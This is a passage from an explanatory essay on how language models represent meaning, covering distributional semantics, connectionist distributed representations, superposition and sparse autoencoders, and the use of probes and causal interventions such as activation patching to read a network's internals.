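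Larger language models contain similar structure. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the arrangement of colour terms inside text-only models partly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes, simple formulas that read a property off a network's internal activity, to estimate the coordinates of places and the dates of historical events from models in Meta's Llama 2 family. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Other researchers have tested whether a game-playing model uses such information by altering its internal representation of the board.

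### Why the months form a circle

Inside many language models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive this from a regularity in ordinary text. After adjusting for how common each month is, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, March and April are about as strongly associated as September and October.

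Word-embedding models such as word2vec approximately reproduce a table of associations between words, so the dot products between their vectors should follow the same rule. The four seasons show how this produces a circle. Suppose that, relative to the average, a season has an association of 2 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −2 with the opposite season. The following vectors have exactly those dot products:

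$$\text{spring}=(\sqrt2,0),\quad \text{summer}=(0,\sqrt2),\quad \text{autumn}=(-\sqrt2,0),\quad \text{winter}=(0,-\sqrt2)$$

They lie a quarter-turn apart on a circle. For the twelve months, numbered j = 1 to 12, the theory gives vectors of this form:

$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\;\dots\right)$$

The first two numbers trace a circle over the year. The later ones cycle faster and add ripples. In real text, the association between months falls roughly exponentially as the gap between them grows. This makes a₁ the largest coefficient, so the circle dominates.

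Years do not repeat in a cycle, so they form a rippled curve instead of a circle. The same reasoning applies in two dimensions to places on a map, and it explains why a linear probe can recover dates and coordinates. The circles and maps were known before this theory, which explained them after the fact. But Karkada and colleagues also derived results that nobody had measured, including how the error in reading off a year should fall as the probe uses more components of the vectors, and their experiments matched these predictions.

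They also removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. The circle remained in vectors of moderate length, because many other words vary with the time of year. A word such as "snow" appears more often with some months than others, so it carries information about where those months belong in the calendar.

The derivation covers word embeddings, which are learned only from co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues found matching shapes in large language models but did not prove that the same process produces them. There is some reason to think it does, since several studies have found that language models learn the correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated patterns.

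*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies a similar approach to categories. It uses WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, such as "dog" to "animal". Words separated by more links are less strongly associated on average, and the paper derives the geometry of whole branches from this pattern. The derivation ignores how individual pairs of words differ from the average.

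If text reflects the structure of the world, models trained on text and models trained on images might represent things in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared such models in 2024 by checking whether items close together in one model were also close together in the other. Better language models matched the image models more closely, but the best score was about 0.16, where 1 would mean that every item had the same neighbours in both. Models trained on text and on images seem to learn some of the same structure, but much of what they learn still differs.

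### Can form alone yield meaning?

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A text-only model receives only the expressions.

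They illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. Then the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot give useful advice.

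The argument holds even if the octopus never makes a mistake. People in an exact mirror image of our world could write the same books as we do, but their word "left" would refer to the direction we call "right". A model trained on their books would be identical to one trained on ours, so the text could not determine which direction the word refers to.

One reply is that a learner who already has the structure needs very little help to connect it to the world. In the mirror example, pointing once to the left would be enough. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested a version of this by teaching models a word such as "left" with a few examples from a small grid written out as text, then testing them on related words such as "right". Smaller models struggled, but the largest could often apply directions it had not been taught. Because the grid was text, this shows that the model could transfer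 the structure, but not whether it had learned what the words refer to.

A mathematical result gives partial support to both sides. William Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that can find out whether two expressions have the same value. It can learn to treat expressions as if it knew their values, provided each expression has the same value wherever it appears. If values change with context, this can become impossible for any computer program. In ordinary language, words such as "here" and "she" regularly refer to different things in different contexts.

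Other replies reject Bender and Koller's account of meaning. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that people can talk about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because a community of speakers connects their word to the trees. They suggest that a language model's words might refer to things in the same way. According to Lenci, people probably need some experience of the world to learn words like "dog" or "walk", but may learn words like "society" largely from how others use them.

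Experiments can decide whether a text-only model recovers a map, copes with a new situation or gives good advice about bears. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early language model, a version of the bear question and got useless answers. Current chatbots can give sensible ones, though they have trained on far more text than the octopus had, including a great deal about bears, and many have also trained on images. If the thought experiment is taken as a forecast of what text-trained models would be unable to do, that forecast needs revising.

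But good answers can't refute the claim that meaning requires a connection to the world if someone defines "meaning" that way. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that "Semantics with no treatment of truth-conditions is not semantics". On his view, even a perfect model of how words are distributed would leave out meaning. If meaning instead consists in relations between words, a text-only model could have a good deal of it. The experiments constrain both views, but we can't use them to decide which is right.

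*What Large Language Models Know* mixes an empirical question with a conceptual one. The essay argues that language models make false statements because nothing links their words to things, and that even their true statements are true by accident. Experiments can test whether models become more accurate, and the essay concedes that human feedback has made such errors less common. Whether an accurate model would have knowledge depends partly on what counts as a justification.

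### What the linguists did not foresee

Harris's hypothesis was about similarity between words. A table of word pairs cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and word2vec gives "bark" a single vector for both the sound and the tree. Modern language models address both problems by repeatedly updating each word's vector using the other words in the passage. Grindrod and colleagues still regard these models as fundamentally distributional, because the models build on vectors that capture how words are distributed. They make an exception for chatbots' further training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

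Harris thought that form and meaning were more strongly linked in connected text than in isolated words, and most strongly in mathematical proofs. He considered a whole discourse the fullest context a linguist could study. But he was describing how to analyse such texts, and did not predict that a system trained on them would write its own proofs.

In-context learning, which Delétang and colleagues used to explain how a text model could compress images, is an even greater surprise. If someone invents a word, uses it in two sentences and asks for a third, the model often uses the word correctly. Harris would have recognised the idea of learning a word from its environments, but he expected linguists to need a large collection of text. His hypothesis does not imply that a system trained on many contexts could learn a new word from two.

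## Do networks represent concepts as patterns over many units, as connectionist psychologists proposed?

Harris and Firth theorized about what a word's contexts reveal, but not about how a machine should store what it learns from them. In the 1980s the connectionists, a group of psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind as a network of simple units, worked on that question. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) proposed that a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many concepts.

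Neural networks do largely represent concepts as patterns over many units. It is less clear whether researchers can sort these patterns into a definite list of concepts, which would make a network's internal activity much easier to interpret.

### Sixteen patterns from four units

In the simplest code, which Hinton and colleagues call a local representation, each concept has its own unit. Four on-off units can then represent four things, such as a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. If each concept is instead a pattern across all four units, the same units can represent 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 things.

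The drawback of a distributed code appears when two things are present at once. With four units, a local code can show a dog and a bird together by switching on both of their units, and its sixteen states cover every combination of four animals. A distributed code that uses each state for a single thing has none left for combinations. If 1100 means "dog" and 0011 means "bird", showing both produces 1111, which already stands for something else.

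Overlap also affects learning. Hinton and colleagues point out that someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose that chimpanzees activate units A, B and C, gorillas activate A, B and D, and the network estimates a liking for onions by adding up the weights from the active units:

| | A | B | C | D | Chimpanzee | Gorilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
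| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning that chimpanzees like onions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| After then learning that gorillas don't | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After many rounds of both facts | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.9 | 0 |

The first lesson raises the estimate for gorillas without any gorilla data, which is generalisation. The second lesson damages what the network had learned about chimpanzees, which is interference. Both effects occur because the two apes share units A and B. With repeated training, the knowledge moves mostly to the units that distinguish the two apes.

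A local code avoids this interference, but it needs a spare unit with suitable connections for every new concept. Hinton and colleagues estimated that in a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, there is a one-in-a-million chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a particular set. A distributed code can represent a new concept as a new pattern over existing units.

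They also showed that vague units can give precise information. Imagine that each unit responds whenever a dot on a sheet of paper falls inside its own circular zone. As the dot moves, the pattern of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones overlap more, so the dot crosses more edges and produces more distinct patterns. For n units with zones of radius r, in a space of k dimensions, the accuracy a follows this rule:

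$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding and warn that it works only when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. If several dots fall within the same zones, the pattern no longer shows where each one is.

A model of reading let them calculate how much sparseness matters. Each middle unit responds to a set of w words and supports every feature of meaning that any of those words has. A feature switches on only if all u active middle units support it. If a share p of all words have a given feature, the chance that it switches on for a word that lacks it is:

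$$f = \left(1-(1-p)^{\,w-1}\right)^{u}$$

With 20 words per unit and 10 active units, the chance is about 1 in 40 million for a feature that 1% of words have, and about 86% for a feature that 20% of words have.

### Hinton's family trees

Earlier demonstrations of generalisation had relied on an experimenter choosing similar patterns for similar concepts. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network that learned the patterns itself. He used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to identify all of Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so no two people were more alike in the input than any other two. The information about the person then had to pass through a layer of six units.

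The trees contained 104 facts, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them. It got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and three in another. Eight tests are too few to establish much, so the six units are more informative. One learned to distinguish English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input did not specify generation or branch. None of the six encoded sex, probably because a relationship such as "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer.

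Most units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had similar patterns. This let the network apply what it learned about one family to the other, as the theory of overlapping patterns predicted.

### Directions and superposition

Hinton's network represented each person as a pattern over many units, though some single units stood for recognisable features. In a large language model, one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for concepts as directions in activation space. If a layer has 4,000 units, its activity is a list of 4,000 numbers, and a direction is a fixed set of proportions among them. The further the activity extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Word2vec's analogies rely on such directions.

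At most 4,000 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, but far more fit if the angles only need to be close to 90 degrees. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these additional directions to represent more features than they have units.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to pass a list of made-up features through a smaller layer and then reconstruct the list. In one test, a network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two units. When all the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

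An opposite pair needs only one unit, which holds the value of feature x minus the value of feature y. The network decodes a positive number as x and a negative one as y. If x is 0.8 and y is absent, the unit holds 0.8 and the network recovers both features correctly. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, the unit holds 0.3, so the network wrongly recovers x as 0.3 and y as 0. But if each feature is independently present 5% of the time, they occur together only 0.25% of the time.

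The 1986 chapter had already stated that this kind of code works only if features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such a code on its own when features are sparse, but doesn't when they are dense. They built their features to be separate and sparse, so the experiment could not show that the concepts in a real language model are also separate and sparse.

### What sparse autoencoders have found

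A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. The general approach is called dictionary learning. It takes the activity h of one layer and calculates a strength f<sub>i</sub>, which is zero or more, for each of a large number of candidate features. It then tries to rebuild h by adding up the features' directions d<sub>i</sub>, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total strength:

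$$L = \Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The number λ sets the size of the penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each activity pattern with few features.

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a small language model. They extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A year later, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers raised its activation far beyond the normal range, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

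Later tests were less encouraging. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tried autoencoder features on 113 classification datasets and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that an ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, and it lowered the priority of this research. The team had no obvious reason to want that result, since it had trained and released a large collection of autoencoders.

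Other studies ask whether the features belong to the network at all:

- Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated test rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models.
- Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. In one large example, only about 30% of the features matched.
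- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered 9% of them while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data.

Some concepts also need more than one direction, such as the circle of months, which needs at least two. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve that bends through several dimensions. A sparse autoencoder tends to split such a curve into many features, each covering a short stretch.

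These results are compatible with distributed representation, since DeepMind's more successful probe also read a direction across many units. But they weaken the further claim that a network's activity breaks down into one correct list of features, each with its own direction. Even a useful feature may partly reflect the size of the autoencoder or the penalty its developers chose.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

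A list of active concepts does not show how they fit together. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn based a famous objection to connectionism on this. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and explained it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that stay the same when rearranged.

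A network with one unit per thought could represent "John loves Mary" without being able to represent "Mary loves John". A network that simply activates "John", "loves" and "Mary" cannot tell the two thoughts apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if a network did build thoughts from parts it could rearrange, it would only implement the kind of symbolic system that connectionists hoped to replace.

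Hinton and colleagues had discussed the problem two years earlier. They described distributed patterns as a way of implementing symbolic schemes, so for them the last point was hardly an objection. Their solution to the problem was to combine each identity with its role before adding the patterns together, so that John as the lover has a different pattern from John as the beloved.

Paul Smolensky worked out a general method for this, using tensor products. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the lover's role (1, 0) and the beloved's role (0, 1). Multiplying each number in a name by each number in its role gives a small table, and adding the tables gives the sentence:

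$$\text{John loves Mary} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Mary loves John} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the names without their roles would give (4, 3) both times. Multiplying either table by a role recovers the person who fills it.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the theory did not explain why people are always systematic, since someone could build a network that wasn't systematic just as easily as one that was.

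Experiments have given each side some support. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks trained on "jump" only as a single command nearly always failed on "jump twice". In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that a network trained on a long series of small made-up languages combined new words about as systematically as people did. The same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts of the form "A is B". When given B, the models generally could not name A unless the fact was in the prompt.

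Distributed networks can behave systematically without anyone building symbols into them, so the objection's broad prediction was wrong. Its narrower point still holds, because whether a network is systematic depends on how it is trained and where it gets its information.

### A shared workspace

In 1988, the cognitive psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind consists of many specialised processes and a global workspace, a small shared store whose contents are available to all of them. People can report what is in the workspace and reason with it, while routine processing goes on outside it.

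Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the model's activity that makes it more likely to produce that token now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a small number of these directions can describe. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

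They also tested whether different processes use the same representation. If they do, exchanging "France" for "China" should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent, and it did. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

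Routine processing was less affected. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it said the language was French but continued the passage in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on what the model says, so we would expect the model to be able to report them. The method did not guarantee that the directions would also play a role in silent reasoning, so that role is better evidence for the analogy. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, welcome the finding but list several differences. The brain's workspace sustains itself through loops of activity, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass. The J-space holds about 25 active directions, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although several directions often belong to one idea.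 Dehaene and Naccache's theory also predicted specialised workspace neurons, but Claude's directions use the same units as everything else, which is closer to the connectionist proposal of 1986.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences, and their experiments do not settle the question. The evidence is also not yet very independent, because Anthropic studied its own models, and Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, discussed the work with the researchers while it was in progress. Hugging Face's *J-Space* makes a start on independent replication by reproducing a small example on an open model.

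### How independent was the connectionists' success?

The connectionists predicted how networks would represent concepts, and then helped to invent the way people train networks. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described back-propagation, the procedure that calculates how the loss depends on each weight. In the family-tree paper, Hinton says that he and his colleagues had tried several learning procedures to get sensible distributed representations, and that back-propagation had been the most successful. They had therefore favoured the method partly because it produced the kind of representation they expected.

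Some overlap is unavoidable, because a layer of 4,000 units cannot give each of 32,000 tokens its own unit. But this shortage of units does not force similar concepts to have similar patterns, and nobody designed the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Elhage's small networks could also have packed their features together regardless of how often those features were active. The connectionists deserve more credit for these results than for the overlap itself.

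Modern networks share this mechanism with the psychologists' models, and the theory applies to them almost directly because it was already about networks of units with adjustable connections. In both, changing a shared weight affects every pattern that uses it. This doesn't show that the brain learns in the same way, and Hinton called back-propagation highly implausible as a model of learning in biological neural networks.

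In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built a language model that learned a vector for each word, so that what it learned from one sentence would carry over to sentences with similar words. They traced the idea of learning distributed representations for symbols to early connectionist work, including Hinton's network trained on family trees.

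## Does the statistician's caution about correlation apply to reading a network's internals?

Many claims about what networks represent rest on trained probes, like those that Gurnee and Tegmark used to estimate dates and coordinates from Llama 2 models. A successful probe shows that a network's activity is correlated with a property, but statisticians have warned for more than a century that two things can be correlated without one causing the other.

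The statistician's caution about correlation applies to reading a network's internals. In experiments from 2019 and 2020, probes recovered properties that a network did not need, and a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the network relied on the property. Researchers then turned to interventions, as a statistician would recommend, and found that interventions can also mislead.

### Seeing a low barometer and making one

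Suppose that storms come on 20% of days, and that a barometer reads low before 90% of storms and on 10% of other days. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand should still expect 20%, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator:

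$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) = 0.69, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.20$$

The statistician Donald Rubin approached the same problem through potential outcomes. A patient would have one outcome with a drug and another without it, and the drug's effect is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both, since the patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Comparing people who chose the drug with people who didn't can mislead, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

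The statistician's caution that correlation does not establish causation also applies to a network's internals, because the input can affect both the activity in a layer and the network's answer. For example, the tense of a sentence may affect both, even if the answer does not depend on that activity. Researchers can test for this dependence by running the network twice on the same input, changing one internal value the second time, and comparing the results.

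### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Early studies often inferred how a network worked directly from a successful probe. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes several such studies. In one approach from 2018, researchers took a probing classifier's high accuracy to mean that the network was tracking the information. Others were more careful and compared their results with probes on untrained networks.

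A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. If it has to label parts of speech, it may memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They gave each word one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. The labels had no linguistic meaning, so a probe could predict them only by memorising. They call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the random labels selectivity.

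| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe's score is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same kind of probe did nearly as well on meaningless labels. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

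Control tasks have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe could learn little by itself. It questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, since either measure alone is easy to game. Control tasks nonetheless remain a common check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents them as one.

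### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A selective probe is good evidence that the network's activity contains the property. Ravichander and colleagues tested whether this means the network needs the property by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from a network trained on this data 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

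Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two versions. In another test, the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.

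Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether a network uses a property by removing that property from its activity. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, deleted the directions in activity space that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then had BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, predict words from what was left. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

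| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could detect where phrases started, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the damage from removal. Six is a small sample, though, and the words BERT had to predict were visible in its input during this test. When the words were hidden, removing the phrase-start information lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions, so BERT may use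 this information slightly.

The random control also limits what can be concluded from another result. To remove the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the 768 directions in the network's activity. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage would have happened whichever directions they deleted.

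The statistician's caution would have been unnecessary here if training had removed everything a network did not need. A successful probe would then have been reliable evidence that the network used the information the probe found.

### Activation patching

Deleting a property is a blunt intervention. Activation patching instead replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

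1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activity of one component with the saved activity from the clean run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. To measure the change, researchers often use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Let D be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The normalised effect is:

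$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If D is 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the effect is (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75, so patching this one component restores three quarters of the difference. Measuring effects in probabilities can distort such comparisons. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

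The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum prompt picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence picks out those that deal with the language. A component that responds the same way to both prompts in a pair will not show up, however important it is.

The direction of the patch also matters. A researcher can put a component's clean activity into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, or put its corrupted activity into the clean run to test whether the clean activity is necessary for the answer.

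| How C depends on A and B | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| C needs only one of them | Restores the answer | No effect |

Either experiment, done alone, would miss A in one of the two cases.

*PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis, which sets an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input. Zhang and Nanda cite Pearl's work when they introduce the technique, and Elazar and colleagues cite a book he co-wrote for the counterfactual question behind their own method. The statistician's caution about correlation therefore changed how researchers study a network's internals.

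### Changing the board inside an Othello model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) combined a probe with an intervention in *Emergent World Representations*. In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. They never gave it the board or the rules, but its first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

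The network had not simply memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Linear probes trained to read whether each square was black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, against about 26% on the untrained network.

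The researchers tested whether the model used this information by keeping its weights fixed and adjusting its activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise use information about the original board. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

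With the intervention, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 positions that could never arise in a legal game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model's moves followed the altered board even in these impossible positions, which is strong evidence that it uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

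The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes worked on the same model when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier results, although a matching score is still a correlation.

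### When interventions mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. One older form of patching corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the key words, instead of swapping them for others, such as replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions, noise made the most important layers of GPT-2 XL look two to five times as important as swapping did. In another test, noise made a component look harmful, although earlier work had shown that it helped. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and recommend swapping words.

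The problem extends beyond noise. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of interventions push activity outside its natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it can switch on pathways that are normally inactive. The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps altered activity closer to natural activity, and reports improvements on artificial tasks.

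Networks can also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%. At that rate, a component that normally adds 1 to the right answer's logit would appear to add only 0.3 when researchers test it by disabling it.

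Patching a single direction carries a subtler risk. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, illustrates it with a network of three middle units that copies its input x to its output:

- Unit 1 holds x, but the output ignores it.
- Unit 2 always holds 0, although the output would add twice its value.
- Unit 3 holds x, and the output adds it.

An input of 1 gives the activity (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Suppose a researcher patches activity from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that raises units 1 and 2 equally. The two units differ by (4, 0) between the runs, and the part of this difference along that direction is (2, 2). Adding it to the first run gives the activity (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

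The patch works perfectly, although unit 1 is disconnected and unit 2 is never active on real inputs. One way to catch the error is to replace both units completely, which gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

A similar mismatch occurs in a real language model. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction that Makelov and colleagues studied reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole component that contained it increased the preference by 8%.

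Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. *Whose Effect Is It?* lends the objection some support. Patching even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine had a larger effect than patching the whole component. Comparing a direction's effect with the whole component's is therefore useful for spotting possible illusions, but it cannot settle every case.

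Even a sound intervention may not answer an engineer's question. Patching may show where a model stores a fact without showing the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. They used patching to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling a fact, then changed the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

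At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between the layer's contribution to recalling a fact and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%. The correlations may have been weak because there was little variation to explain, as edits had an average success score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other models, editing methods and measures of success. An edit can apparently override a fact at a layer that normally contributes little to recalling it.

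### Is there only one correct explanation?

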